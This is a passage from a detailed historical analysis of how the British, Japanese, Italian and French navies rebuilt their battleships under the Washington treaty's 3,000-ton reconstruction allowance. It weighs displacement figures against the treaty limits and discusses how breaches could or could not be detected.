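| *Renown* | 1936–39, mostly after expiry | 29,500 | About 30,750 | About 1,250 over |
| *Valiant* | 1937–39, all after expiry | 30,500 | More than 31,000 | At least 500 over |
| *Queen Elizabeth* | 1937–41, all after expiry | 30,500 | More than 31,000 | At least 500 over |

*Texas* supposedly weighed exactly as much after gaining bulges and deck armor as it had before. Lighter boilers explain only part of this. The old rating also included fuel, which the new one left out. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the Americans complied and the British cheated.

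That could have put *Pennsylvania* over the allowance. *Marine Review* gives the ship's 1916 displacement as 31,400 tons, the same as its treaty rating, at a draft of 28 feet 10 inches. If about 1,500 tons of that was oil, the ship weighed 29,900 tons without it. The increase to 33,100 tons would then be 3,200 tons, slightly over the allowance instead of 1,300 tons under it. This estimate is rough, and some of the increase did not come from protection, which was arguably all the clause counted.

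The table may instead overstate how much weight the British ships gained after 1922. Their ratings were close to the weights their designers had planned, but the ships had grown heavier in service during the war. The *Royal Sovereigns* had also gained most of their bulges before the treaty existed. *Warspite* was listed at 31,100 tons before its second rebuilding, so that work seems to have made it lighter, which fits Duff Cooper's 1938 statement to Parliament.

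The published weights therefore cannot show whether either navy broke the 3,000-ton limit, but they show that the British approach of the 1930s, which offset the weight of new armor with lighter machinery, would have met a limit on net growth.

### Kuehn's argument, and whether money mattered more

Many American naval officers thought the treaty had weakened their fleet. John Kuehn, a historian and former naval aviator, argues nearly the opposite in his 2008 book *Agents of Innovation*. In a U.S. Naval Institute interview with the same title, he calls it a myth that the treaty was uniformly bad for naval innovation.

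Kuehn's argument starts with the treaty's ban on new fortifications in the western Pacific. Without strong bases there, a fleet fighting Japan would have to bring its support with it and capture islands as it advanced. The General Board wrote a naval policy around the treaty in 1922 and planned the fleet to match. Kuehn argues that the treaty's limits helped bring about the modernization of battleships under the reconstruction clause, floating dry docks that could travel with the fleet, and designs for a cruiser with a flight deck.

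The conversion to oil fits this account well, since a battleship with twice the range is more useful in an ocean without bases. The halt on new ships also supports his case. Without the halt, the Navy would have scrapped *Texas* and *New York* later in the 1920s, according to battleshiptexas.info.

But the ideas behind this work predated the treaty. The US Navy had designed *Nevada* to burn oil before the First World War, and the British were fitting bulges during it. Kuehn's counterintuitive case in *Agents of Innovation* depends on what the Navy would have built without a treaty, and nobody can know that. Pearlman (2010), in a review of the book, thinks Kuehn proves his case "hands down," but that seems too strong.

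Even without the treaty, Congress might not have paid for a better fleet. In his 1966 doctoral thesis, *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, Andrade doubts that the United States would ever have finished its big 1916 building program. He concludes that naval planners adjusted to the treaty limits "far more easily than they were able to abide Congressional neglect." His evidence is mostly about new ships, especially cruisers, but the refits followed a similar pattern. The Navy had to wait for Congress to fund the refit of each group of ships, and Congress readily approved the most expensive group once legislators wanted the jobs.

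The five newest battleships are the best evidence that money mattered more than the clause. The treaty allowed each 3,000 tons of extra protection. In 1930 Rear Admiral Yarnell told senators that strengthening the decks of *Maryland*, *Colorado* and *West Virginia* would make the American battle fleet about equal to the British. Rear Admiral Reeves called this a "patch job" that would not bring the three up to the standard of *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Both opinions appear in the Senate Committee on Naval Affairs' *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930).

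In 1933 Navy Secretary Claude Swanson announced a $77 million plan to modernize battleships, chiefly these five, by adding bulges, stronger decks and new boilers. Time reported that the money would come from public works funds. The treaty's limits ended in 1936, but the Navy had not rebuilt any of the five when war broke out in Europe in 1939.

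## Japan's two rounds of reconstruction

Between 1924 and 1940 the Imperial Japanese Navy rebuilt all ten capital ships that the treaty let it keep, three of them twice. Unlike the Americans, the Japanese also rebuilt their newest battleships, *Nagato* and *Mutsu*, and finished them in less than three years.

According to Osprey Publishing, the Japanese navy called work on this scale *kaizo*, or modernization conversion, to distinguish it from *kaiso*, an ordinary refit. Its officials could therefore hardly have argued that the work was too minor to count as reconstruction.

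### A smaller fleet with longer-ranged guns

Japan kept ten capital ships against eighteen American ones, and after 1930 it had nine against fifteen. In a simple model of combat that the engineer F. W. Lanchester published during the First World War, a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers if every ship can fire at any enemy ship. Nine ships then have (9 ÷ 15)², or 36 percent, of the strength of fifteen equal ones. To make the fight even, each Japanese ship would have had to be nearly three times as effective as an American one.

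Japanese planners still hoped to defeat the US Navy in one decisive battle, and one way to do this was to open fire before the Americans could reply. Roberts (2025), in *Warship 2025*, summarizes the historian Hans Lengerer's view that the rebuilding was meant above all to outrange the American ships. Lengerer gives the guns' elevation as 33 degrees and their range as 30,000 meters (about 32,800 yards).

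Thirteen American ships could fire only 21,800 to 23,100 yards until the US Navy began increasing the maximum elevation of their guns, so Japanese ships could have hit them from up to about 10,000 yards beyond that range. An American battleship at 21 knots would have needed 14 minutes to cover those 10,000 yards if the Japanese ships stayed where they were. If the Japanese ships steamed away at 25 knots, the American ship would never have come within range, though the Japanese could then have fired only their rear turrets.

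Few shells would have hit at such ranges. The plan was also much less useful against any American ship whose maximum gun elevation the US Navy had increased to 30 degrees, because that ship could fire about as far.

### The Kongo class in the 1920s

The navy began with its oldest capital ships, the battlecruisers *Kongo*, *Hiei*, *Kirishima* and *Haruna*, which dated from 1913 to 1915. They were fast but thinly armored, with an 8-inch belt and a main armored deck three-quarters of an inch thick.

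Japan modified the guns first. According to Navypedia's *Kongo battlecruisers*, it raised their maximum elevation from 25 degrees to 33 between 1923 and 1925. Ignoring air resistance, this adds about 19 percent to their range. Bellairs seems to have been right, then, when he told Parliament in May 1923 that Japan had voted money for such work. The Japanese were already making the change when Hughes reported in January 1925 that Japan considered it minor and lawful.

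*Haruna* was in the dockyard for the main reconstruction from March 1924 to July 1928. *Kirishima* and *Kongo* followed. The yards added bulges that widened each ship from 92 feet to 96. According to Navypedia, the new underwater protection could withstand 200 kg (440 pounds) of TNT. The yards also thickened the main deck to 3.1 inches over the machinery and 4.7 inches over the magazines. If machinery lay under two-thirds of a 36,000-square-foot deck, the new plating would have weighed about 1,900 tons.

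They also replaced the 36 boilers with 10, or 16 in *Haruna*, but kept the old turbines. Because the hulls were wider and the engines were no more powerful, the ships slowed from 27.5 knots to 25.9. The navy reclassified them as battleships in June 1931.

Osprey Publishing treats this round as legal and writes that the navy could not change the propulsion system. The clause does not mention engines, so only the strict reading would have required this. But Japan took a looser view of gun elevation, and the new boilers were already a large change to the propulsion system. Japan may have kept the turbines as much to save money as to comply with the treaty.

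### Whether the first round fit the allowance

Comparing the weights with the treaty depends on whether the Japanese ratings were in long tons, as the official British printing implies, or in metric tons, as in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. American wartime intelligence supports the British printing. Division of Naval Intelligence's *Fuso* (1942) lists that ship at 30,600 tons in normal condition, exactly its treaty rating, and *World Battleships List* gives the *Kongo* class 27,500 tons normal, also its treaty rating. The ratings were almost certainly in long tons, and the metric heading looks like a copying error. Even if the ratings were metric, the limits would be only about 430 to 530 tons lower, and every ship would stay on the same side of its limit.

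After the first round, the *Kongo* class had a standard displacement of 29,330 tons. The limit was 30,500 tons (the rating of 27,500 plus 3,000), so the ships appear to have been 1,170 tons under it.

But normal displacement includes some fuel, and standard displacement does not. On the 1942 sheet, *Fuso*'s standard displacement is 1,270 tons less than its normal displacement. The US Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI) lists the *Ise* class at 29,990 tons standard, also 1,270 tons below its rating. Subtracting 1,270 tons from the *Kongo* rating gives 26,230 tons, the same weight listed for the class in the Naval Historical Center's *Hiei*.

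From that starting point, the first round added 3,100 tons, 100 more than the treaty allowed. Navies measured these ships too roughly for so small an excess to mean much, but the figure does suggest that the Japanese designers used the whole allowance and had none left for a second round. If only the protective work counted toward the limit, they may already have exceeded it by more, because removing boilers offset part of the weight that the protection added.

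### New engines and a longer stern

*Haruna* returned to the dockyard in August 1933, five years after its first reconstruction. This time the navy replaced the turbines as well as the boilers and lengthened the stern by about 25 feet.

| | As built | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement (tons) | About 26,230 | 29,330 | 31,720 to 32,350 |
| Boilers | 36 | 10 or 16 | 8 or 11 |
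| Engine power (horsepower) | 64,000 | 64,000 | 136,000 |
| Top speed (knots) | 27.5 | 25.9 | 30.5 |
| Deck over magazines (inches) | 0.75 | 4.7 | 6 |
| Gun elevation (degrees) | 25 | 33 | 43 |

Under the cube rule, going from 25.9 knots to 30.5 takes 63 percent more power. The navy more than doubled the power, partly because the ships had become heavier and partly because at this speed much of the power goes into making waves. The longer stern reduced that loss, but most of the new speed came from the engines. The speed at which wave drag becomes severe rises with the square root of a ship's length, so a hull 3.5 percent longer can go about 1.75 percent faster, or half a knot, before meeting the same resistance.

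The ships now burned only oil and could steam 10,000 nautical miles at 18 knots, compared with 8,000 at 14 knots when new. They also got eight 5-inch anti-aircraft guns, a catapult and three seaplanes, which could spot for the main guns. Increasing the main guns' maximum elevation from 33 to 43 degrees added at most about 9 percent to their range, since 43 degrees is close to the best angle in a vacuum.

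At 30.5 knots, these were the only Japanese battleships that could keep up with the navy's fast carriers, and Naval Historical Review describes them operating with the carrier forces in the Pacific war. Carriers may not have been the original reason for the speed. Japan had only four carriers in 1933, and Roberts presents speed as another way to win the decisive battle. Carriers probably mattered more by the time the navy rebuilt *Hiei*, the last of the four battleships.

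This table sets each ship against the limit of 30,500 tons:

| Ship | First round | Second round | Standard displacement afterward | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Haruna* | March 1924–July 1928 | August 1933–September 1934 | 32,156 | 1,656 |
| *Kirishima* | March 1927–March 1930 | November 1934–June 1936 | 31,980 | 1,480 |
| *Kongo* | September 1929–March 1931 | June 1935–January 1937 | 31,720 | 1,220 |
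| *Hiei* | Became a training ship instead | April 1936–January 1940 | 32,350 | 1,850 |

Japan carried out the second round while still bound by the treaties, except for most of the work on *Hiei*, though popular histories often place the round after Japan had left them. *Haruna* was finished three months before Japan gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty then had more than two years to run.

### Fuso, Ise and Nagato

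The navy rebuilt the other six battleships between 1930 and 1937. It started with *Fuso* and *Yamashiro*, rebuilding each in two phases, though *Yamashiro*'s ran together. All six got bulges, thicker decks and new machinery.

| | *Fuso*, *Yamashiro* | *Ise*, *Hyuga* | *Nagato*, *Mutsu* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty rating | 30,600 | 31,260 | 33,800 |
| Rating plus 3,000 tons | 33,600 | 34,260 | 36,800 |
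| Standard displacement before | 29,330 | 29,990 | 32,720 |
| Standard displacement after | About 34,700 | About 35,800 | About 39,100 |
| Over the limit | About 1,100 | About 1,500 | About 2,300 |
| Speed before and after (knots) | 22.5, then 24.7 | 23, then about 25 | 26.5, then 25 |
| Gun elevation before and after (degrees) | 30, then 43 | 25 to 30, then 43 | 30 to 35, then 43 |
| Work finished | Both in 1935 | *Hyuga* September 1936, *Ise* March 1937 | *Nagato* January 1936, *Mutsu* September 1936 |

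The weights before rebuilding come from the American intelligence sheets, and those after rebuilding are postwar estimates. Accounts differ on the original gun elevation of the *Ise* and *Nagato* classes.

*Nagato* and *Mutsu* became slower because the navy used their gains for protection. This made sense because the navy planned to fight in one line, which can go no faster than its slowest ship. Osprey Publishing writes that the navy wanted to bring the whole battle fleet to a uniform standard, and all six ships ended up with a top speed of about 25 knots.

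### What broke the treaty and what it left open

All ten Japanese ships ended up more than 3,000 tons above their treaty ratings. Seven passed the 3,000-ton limit in work the navy finished before the treaty expired on 31 December 1936: *Haruna*, *Kirishima*, *Fuso*, *Yamashiro*, *Nagato*, *Mutsu* and *Hyuga*. *Kongo* left the yard in January 1937 and *Ise* in March, but most of the work on both was done while the treaty was in force, and *Kongo* was running trials in November 1936.

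These increases were larger than the ratings suggest. Compared with its standard displacement before any reconstruction, *Kongo* gained about 5,500 tons, *Fuso* about 5,400, *Ise* about 5,800 and *Nagato* about 6,400. The British ships that finished over the limit in treaty years exceeded it by a few hundred tons. Differences in measurement could explain that excess, but not increases of about twice the allowance. Even if Navypedia's rebuilt weights were in metric tons, *Kongo* would still be about 700 tons over.

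Japan's best defense would have been that the treaty's 3,000-ton allowance covered only bulges and deck armor. On that reading, *Nagato* complied only if about 3,400 tons of its gain came from something else. Taller superstructures and new anti-aircraft guns added weight, but the new machinery was probably lighter than the old, so the protection would have weighed even more than the net gain implies. Japan could also have claimed a fresh 3,000 tons for each reconstruction. That would cover *Haruna*'s second round, which added about 2,800 tons, but not the work on *Nagato* or the *Ise* class, which gained far more than 3,000 tons in a single reconstruction.

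The powers may also have reached an informal understanding. According to Osprey Publishing, delegates at the 1930 London conference agreed that navies could modernize their old battleships more extensively than the Washington treaty had envisaged, and the Japanese began rebuilding *Fuso* and *Yamashiro* promptly afterward. This is plausible, since Alexander told Parliament that year about a similar arrangement over the American ships. The understanding could well have covered new engines and higher gun elevation. But the text of the London treaty does not change the 3,000-ton allowance, and there is no sign that anyone agreed informally to double it.

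The other changes are harder to call breaches:

- **New turbines and longer sterns.** Only the strict reading forbade them, and Britain and the United States also fitted new turbines.
- **Higher gun elevation.** Japan had always held that this was lawful, and by 1930 Britain had dropped its objection to the American work.
- **Thicker barbettes.** A barbette is the fixed armored cylinder under a turret. The yards thickened those of the *Kongo* class from 10 inches to 12. This was vertical armor, so it was neither deck protection nor, in the usual sense, side armor.

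Some accounts also say that the yards thickened the weaker parts of the *Kongo* belt to a uniform 8 inches. That would have broken the ban on altering side armor, regardless of how little weight it added. Navypedia lists the same belt thicknesses before and after, so the claim is doubtful.

Writers disagree about how much Japan violated the treaty in rebuilding these ships. *Wrong Battleships*, a reader's letter in American Heritage replying to a 1985 article, maintains that Japan rebuilt *Kongo*, *Haruna* and *Kirishima* in accordance with the treaty and that *Hiei* was the only possible violation. Other writers say that the armor work alone added nearly 4,000 tons to each ship of the class and broke the treaty. That number is close to the difference between the ships' rated and final weights, so it probably covers both rounds of reconstruction and includes much besides armor.

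The letter correctly states that other navies did similar kinds of work, but it omits weight. On weight, the accusers have the better case about the second round but a weak one about the first. *Hiei* is the easiest of the four ships to defend because most of its rebuilding happened after the limits had lapsed.

### How Japan disarmed and restored Hiei

*Hiei* entered the Kure dockyard for reconstruction in October 1929, a few months before the London conference. The conference chose *Hiei* as the one capital ship Japan would give up, but the London treaty, in the text published by NavWeaps, let Japan keep it for training if the navy partly disarmed it. The yard paused the work, changed the plan and finished a very different ship in December 1932.

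| Part of the ship | What the treaty required | What the navy did |
|---|---|---|
| Main guns | Remove all but three turrets | Removed one of four turrets |
| Side armor | Remove the belt between the first and last barbettes | Removed the main and upper belts |
| Boilers | Remove or disable all that the ship did not need for 18 knots | Removed 25 of 36 |
| Torpedo tubes | Remove or disable | Removed |
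| Secondary guns | No requirement | Removed all sixteen |
| Turbines and hull | No requirement | Kept |

The ship's standard displacement fell to 19,500 tons, and its engine power fell from 64,000 horsepower to 13,800. In this condition it could not have fought a battleship, but it still had six 14-inch guns, and a dockyard could replace the missing parts.

A navy can make a ship's loss permanent by destroying the parts that would be hardest to rebuild. The London treaty required this when an owner turned a warship into a hulk: the owner had to mutilate the propeller shafts and main engines "beyond repair." For *Hiei*, Japan only had to remove parts, and the treaty did not say what it had to do with the turret or the armor plates afterward. A Naval Historical Center photograph from August 1933 shows the recesses in the side of the hull where the armor belt had been, so the yard still had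 a place to fit new plates. The missing boilers were not a major obstacle either, since the navy was replacing the boilers in the sister ships anyway.

The promises about future use were weaker too. A power that kept a ship as a target promised "not to recondition it for warlike service," while one that kept a ship for training promised only not to use it for any combatant purpose. Both promises lapsed with the treaty at the end of 1936.

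According to Navypedia, the restoration began at Kure in April 1936, almost nine months before the treaty expired. In January 1938 the British naval correspondent Hector Bywater reported that the rearming had begun the previous year, according to Papers Past's *Rearming of Battleships*. Both dates could be right if the yard started with the machinery and superstructure and left the guns and belt until 1937.

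Reinstalling the fourth turret or the side armor in 1936 would have breached the treaty, which let Japan keep the ship only in its reduced condition. The treaty also required Japan to remove boilers beyond those needed for 18 knots, so installing enough for 30 knots would have been a breach too, though preparing the hull for them might not have been.

The navy restored *Hiei*'s side armor and fourth turret, and gave the ship the same new engines, longer stern and 43-degree gun elevation as its sister ships. It also fitted a new tower-like superstructure that served as a trial for the battleship *Yamato*, then still being designed. Bywater reported proposals in Britain to rearm the training ship *Iron Duke* in response, but Britain never did.

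*Hiei* returned to service in January 1940 with a top speed of about 30 knots. By Navypedia's dates, the restoration had taken 45 months, while the second reconstruction of each sister ship took 13 to 19 months. A lower priority or a crowded dockyard may explain some of the difference, but replacing the missing armor and armament must have accounted for part of it.

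## Italy's reconstructions and the Franco-Italian exception

When Italian dockyards finished rebuilding *Conte di Cavour* and *Giulio Cesare* in 1937, only about 40 percent of the original structure remained. The treaty allowed Italy more extensive changes than the larger powers, because its reconstruction clause let France and Italy increase their ships' armor and enlarge their guns to as much as 16 inches, within the weight limit for bulges. France hardly used this exception.

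### Why France and Italy got an exception

The historian Brian Sullivan, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), writes that the exception recognized the "greater obsolescence" of the French and Italian dreadnoughts (battleships modeled on HMS *Dreadnought*). They were obsolete more because of their design than their age. *Conte di Cavour* entered service in 1915, the same year as *Warspite*, but with 12-inch guns instead of 15-inch ones, because Italy could not make larger guns when the navy ordered the ship.

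The First World War widened the gap. France suspended work on five stronger battleships and Italy on one, the *Francesco Caracciolo*, whose hull it sold in 1920. Neither country finished any of them as a battleship, while the United States, Britain and Japan kept adding ships with 14-inch to 16-inch guns.

Obsolescence doesn't fully explain the exception, though, because the Americans also kept some ships with 12-inch guns and got no right to rearm them. This was probably because the Americans also had newer ships, while France and Italy had nothing better than three French ships with 13.4-inch guns.

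The exception was also one of several concessions to the two countries. France first asked for 350,000 tons of battleships. It then accepted 175,000, but asked to start replacing its twenty-year-old ships in 1927, according to *Balfour's Straight Talk to France*, a newspaper report from December 1921. The treaty allowed this, and Italy got the same terms because Hughes had proposed that the two navies be equal. It is unclear which country, if either, asked for the right to fit bigger guns.

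Fandom's wiki article *Richelieu-class battleship* instead attributes the exception to France and Italy wanting only to modernize their existing ships, with no intention of building ships like the newest foreign ones. This fairly describes what the two countries could afford, but not what their admirals wanted. According to Sullivan, the French navy still had serious plans after the war to finish its suspended battleships and was considering a new class with 18-inch guns.

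### Rebuilding Conte di Cavour and Giulio Cesare

Italy left the exception almost unused for eleven years. Between 1928 and 1932 its naval leaders considered building new battlecruisers of 18,000 or 23,000 tons but decided that such ships would be too weak. In October 1933 they began rebuilding the two old battleships instead. The main changes were these:

1. **Fewer guns.** Each ship had thirteen guns in five turrets. The dockyards removed the middle turret and its three guns. A three-gun turret weighed about 730 tons, so this freed a lot of weight, and space in the middle of the ship near the engines and boilers.
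2. **Larger guns.** Workers bored out the other ten guns from 12 inches to 12.6, which meant machining away the inside of each barrel and fitting a new lining. The shells went from 996 pounds to 1,157. The yards also raised the guns' maximum elevation from 20 degrees to 27, and their range grew from about 26,000 yards to 31,300.
3. **A longer hull.** The yards built a new bow over the old one, which made each ship 34 feet longer.
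4. **New engines.** Eight boilers replaced twenty or more. Two geared turbines drove two propellers instead of four, and engine power rose from about 31,000 horsepower to 75,000.
5. **Thicker armor.** The armored decks had totaled about 2 inches. They now totaled 5.3 inches over the machinery and 6.5 over the magazines. The yards also added 2 inches to the barbettes.
6. **New underwater protection.** Umberto Pugliese, a general in the navy's engineering corps, designed a system built around a large hollow cylinder inside a compartment of oil or water. A torpedo explosion was supposed to spend its energy crushing the cylinder.

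*Giulio Cesare* reached 28.2 knots on trials in December 1936, six knots more than any ship of the class had reached when new. In service the ships made about 27 knots. No other navy gained as much speed from a reconstruction. If power rises with the cube of speed, going from 22 knots to 27 takes about 85 percent more power, but the Italians added about 140 percent because the ships were also heavier and had more wave drag.

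The gain in firepower was less clear. With three fewer guns, the weight of a full salvo fell by about 11 percent, from 12,900 pounds to 11,600, although each shell was heavier and could travel farther. The bored-out guns also scattered their shells widely.

The old hull caused worse problems. It had too little room for a cylinder as large as Pugliese's system needed, so the protection was not fully effective against 1930s torpedoes. The deck armor was split into several layers across three decks, which made it weaker than its total thickness suggests.

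The rebuilt ships also sat deeper in the water, by 2.4 to 3.7 feet at full load. The thickest part of the belt had originally reached about 4 feet above the waterline, so almost all of it was now underwater, with only thinner plates above. The exception would have let Italy thicken the upper side, but the new armor seems to have gone to the decks, the barbettes and the conning tower (the armored post from which officers steered in battle).

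Italy rebuilt its other two dreadnoughts, *Caio Duilio* and *Andrea Doria*, along the same lines between 1937 and 1940. They could reach about 26 knots afterward. The treaty had expired before this work began, so the clause did not restrict it.

### Testing the work against the text

The special concessions gave Italy the legal basis for only part of the work on the four ships, and not the most radical part, although Sullivan writes that they were the basis for the "radical reconstruction" of all four. Italy no longer needed a legal basis to rebuild *Duilio* and *Andrea Doria*.

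| Change to the first two ships | Did the exception permit it? | Could the other powers have done the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Guns enlarged to 12.6 inches | Yes | No |
| Thicker barbettes and conning tower | Yes | Doubtful |
| Thicker decks | It did not need to | Yes |
| Pugliese's cylinders | It did not need to | Yes, if they counted as a bulge |
| Three fewer main guns | No | No |
| Higher gun elevation | No | Yes, on the American and Japanese reading |
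| New engines and a longer bow | No | Only on the loose reading |

The larger guns were plainly legal. The exception, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, let France and Italy increase "the calibre of the guns now carried," which describes boring out an old gun even better than fitting a new one. Italy used little of this right, which allowed guns of up to 16 inches. Much heavier guns would have needed new turrets, and Italian industry had difficulty making large guns.

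Removing three guns broke the literal terms of the clause. The delegates barred any change in the number of main guns, not just an increase, and the exception did not cover the number. Losing guns normally makes a ship weaker, but here removing the turret made room for speed and protection. The ban on reducing the number of guns was therefore useful because it stopped a navy from trading guns for something more valuable.

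Most of Pugliese's system lay inside the hull, so it was not a bulge in the ordinary sense, and the ships became only about 2 feet wider. But it was meant to defend against torpedoes, and it would be odd to allow an outer compartment but forbid an inner one that did the same job.

The new engines and the longer bow did not depend on the exception, and Italy's case for them was the same as Japan's. Most of the changes that made these ships so different from the originals were therefore open to every power equally, because the clause did not mention them.

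### The weight limit

Italy still had to keep to the 3,000-ton allowance. The treaty rated each of the two ships at 22,500 metric tons, or 22,145 long tons, so the limit for each was 25,145 long tons. The rebuilt ships had a standard displacement of about 26,140 tons, which was about 1,000 tons over the limit.

As with the Japanese ships, the size of the excess depends on the starting weight:

| Method | Before | After | Increase |
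|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty rating to standard displacement | 22,145 | 26,140 | About 4,000 |
| Original normal load to standard displacement | 23,088 | 26,140 | About 3,050 |
| Full load minus all fuel, both times | About 22,800 | About 26,500 | About 3,700 |

The third method is the fairest because it compares the ship in the same condition before and after. The second is the most favorable to Italy, because the original figure probably includes some fuel. Even by that method, the ships were about 50 tons over the limit.

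If only the protective work counted, the excess was probably larger. By one figure, the reconstruction included 3,227 tons of armor. That may include old plates that stayed in place, but if all of it was new, the armor used up the allowance even without Pugliese's cylinders. Removing the turret would then have hidden much of the added weight.

Italy could have pointed out that neither ship was complete when the treaty expired on 31 December 1936. That defense is weak for *Giulio Cesare*, which was running trials at 28 knots that month and must have had nearly all of its new weight aboard.

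### When a rebuilt ship becomes a new one

If the two reconstructions had counted as new construction, Italy would have had to give up much larger ships. Under the London agreement of 1930, Italy could still start 70,000 tons of new battleships before the end of 1936. In October 1934 it used the whole allowance to start *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto*, each officially displacing 35,000 tons. The two rebuilt ships together displaced about 52,000 tons, so counting them against the allowance would have left about 18,000 tons, not enough for either new battleship.

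The treaty had no rule for deciding when a reconstruction became a new ship. There are at least three ways to approach the question.

Only 40 percent of *Conte di Cavour*'s original structure remained, so it would count as a new ship under a simple majority test. But according to *Foreign Relations of the United States*, breaking up a ship under the treaty's scrapping rules meant destroying or removing all its machinery, boilers and armor, and all its deck, side and bottom plating. *Conte di Cavour* kept its belt and much of its hull, so by that standard the old ship still existed. This standard is too easy to pass, since a yard could replace everything except a few bottom plates and still claim to have the same ship.

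The rules also defined an earlier stage of scrapping, at which a ship had lost its guns, turrets and other essential equipment and was "incapable of further warlike service." *Conte di Cavour* must have come close to this condition partway through its reconstruction. Italy could put everything back in improved form because the treaty listed the ship as retained. If the treaty had listed it for immediate scrapping, Article XIII would have barred Italy from making it a warship again.

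**What the work cost.** Sullivan thinks Italy should have spent the money for its four reconstructions on one more *Vittorio Veneto* and on finishing two sister ships sooner. This implies that each reconstruction cost something over a quarter as much as a new battleship, although he gives no calculation. Two other comparisons give similar results:

- Soon after the war, according to the same chapter, Italy could have rebuilt the wrecked dreadnought *Leonardo da Vinci* for 50 million lire or finished the *Caracciolo* for at least 150 million. Rebuilding would have cost a third as much at most.
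- France put the cost of a new battleship at £300 a ton in February 1936, according to *Naval Talks*, a newspaper report on that year's London conference. A 35,000-ton ship would then cost £10.5 million, and the £2.4 million that Britain spent on *Warspite* was 23 percent of that.

Even a deep reconstruction cost much less than a new ship. But a limit based on cost would be hard to enforce across countries, because Italian steel cost two and a half to four times as much as foreign steel, and a government could move some of the expense into another budget.

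The rebuilt Italian battleships are best compared with *Dunkerque*, a French battlecruiser begun in 1932. *Dunkerque* displaced about 26,500 tons, carried eight 13-inch guns and could make about 30 knots. The Italian ships displaced nearly the same, carried ten 12.6-inch guns and made 27 knots. Sullivan rates them only slightly inferior to the French ship. If his judgment is right, Italy got most of the value of a new ship for perhaps a quarter or a third of the price. But he may overrate them, because their armor belt was submerged and their torpedo protection was shallow.

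These tests give conflicting results, and whether the rebuilt *Conte di Cavour* counts as a new ship depends on what a government wants the limit to do. The old hull still had real drawbacks, so calling her a new ship goes too far. But a limit on new battleships is meant to restrain fighting power, and for that purpose the reconstruction was much closer to building a ship than to repairing one. It was also the closest any navy came to the evasion that Salmond said the clause should prevent. A weight limit could not catch this, because a yard can replace most of a ship without making it heavier.

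### Why France built new ships instead

France refitted five old dreadnoughts: *Courbet*, *Paris*, *Bretagne*, *Provence* and *Lorraine*. The work included higher gun elevation, more oil-burning boilers and better fire control. The ships kept guns of the same caliber and stayed slow, at around 20 knots. *World Battleships List* notes that *Lorraine* lost its middle turret in the 1930s and gained eight 3.9-inch anti-aircraft guns. France therefore broke the letter of the same rule on the number of main guns as Italy had, but gained much less from it.

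At first France had little reason to do more. It had seven dreadnoughts to Italy's five in 1921, and its government had already given new battleships a low priority. *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic*, a study of French naval policy, says that French planners had given up on a global navy because they knew the country could not afford one after the war. They wanted cruisers, destroyers and submarines, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, to protect the routes across the Mediterranean and to the colonies.

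When France resumed building battleships in the 1930s, it could afford new ones more easily than Italy could. Italy's national income was 63 percent of France's in 1929 and 60 percent in 1937, according to figures in Goldstein and Maurer. The cost was still a strain for France, and *Naval Talks* reports that it appealed directly to Washington in 1936 to cut the limit for new battleships from 35,000 tons to 27,500. At £300 a ton, that would have saved £2.25 million on each ship, almost as much as Britain had paid to rebuild *Warspite*.

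### How the two programs affected each other

France began *Dunkerque* in December 1932, mainly as an answer to Germany's new *Deutschland* class of fast armored ships. French officials also considered how Italy would react to the ship. *Dunkerque* was ultimately fitted with 13-inch guns, but minutes of a French Senate committee record one speaker discussing whether France might fit 12-inch guns instead if Britain asked, as a step toward an agreement between France and Italy. The speaker would not accept any discussion of the ship's construction itself.

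*Dunkerque* could make 30 knots. Italy's battleships could make only about 22, so they could neither catch it nor get away from it. Ten months after France laid down *Dunkerque*, Italy began rebuilding *Conte di Cavour* and *Giulio Cesare*. The timing and the emphasis on speed suggest that *Dunkerque* was a large part of the reason.

Italy then started two 35,000-ton ships in October 1934, which put pressure on France. That November, France began the *Strasbourg*, a second *Dunkerque* with thicker armor, and in October 1935 it began the 35,000-ton *Richelieu*. *Dunkerque* and *Strasbourg* had used about 53,000 tons of France's 70,000-ton allowance, so *Richelieu* exceeded it. France seems to have worried more about Italy's new ships than its rebuilt ones, which *Dunkerque* could already match.

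By June 1940 Italy had two new battleships and two rebuilt ones, with two more about to rejoin the fleet. France had two new battlecruisers and the five partly modernized dreadnoughts. Sullivan considers the Italian force superior then, but thinks France would have regained the lead by 1941, when *Richelieu* and its sister ship *Jean Bart* would have been ready.

He blames Mussolini for the reconstructions, arguing that he cared more about the number of battleships than their quality. With hindsight, another new battleship or a few aircraft carriers might have been more useful. But in 1933 Italy needed faster ships soon. The first two reconstructions were ready in 1937, while *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto* did not enter service until 1940. Italian yards were also slow and inefficient. Between 1922 and 1939 the Italian navy spent about 11 percent more than the French but built or modernized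 only about 87 percent as much tonnage. Money taken from the old ships might not have produced a new one in time for the war.

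## Reporting, enforcement and later changes to the rule

Italy did not have to tell the other powers that it was rebuilding *Conte di Cavour* and *Giulio Cesare*, because the Washington treaty's reporting rules covered only new capital ships. A power replacing an old ship had to name it and report the new ship's dates of authorization, keel-laying and completion, along with its standard displacement, length, beam and draft. The treaty also provided no inspectors, so a government that suspected a breach had to find the evidence itself.

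American and British refits were fairly public, because Congress voted the money for each group of ships and British ministers had to answer questions in Parliament, so Britain was able to complain about American gun elevation before any dockyard started work. Mussolini's government faced no such questioning, and the Japanese navy told outsiders less and less during the 1930s.

### What an outsider could see

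Anyone who saw *Conte di Cavour* at anchor after 1937 could tell that it had lost its middle turret. The *Kongo* class went from three funnels to two, which suggested that the ships had fewer boilers inside.

The new stern made a *Kongo*-class ship only 3.5 percent longer, so a casual observer would probably have missed the change. An analyst with a clear photograph from the side could have checked the length by comparing the hull with a known distance, such as that between two turrets.

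Nobody outside the ship could see how thick its deck was, or reliably judge its weight from the waterline. *Nagato* could carry about 5,000 tons of oil, enough to change its draft by roughly 50 inches, while an extra 3,000 tons of armor would change it by about 30. An observer who did not know how full the tanks were could not have detected a breach of the limit from the waterline.

Engine power was hidden too. An observer could time a ship at sea and estimate the power from its speed, but only if the captain happened to be running the engines at full power.

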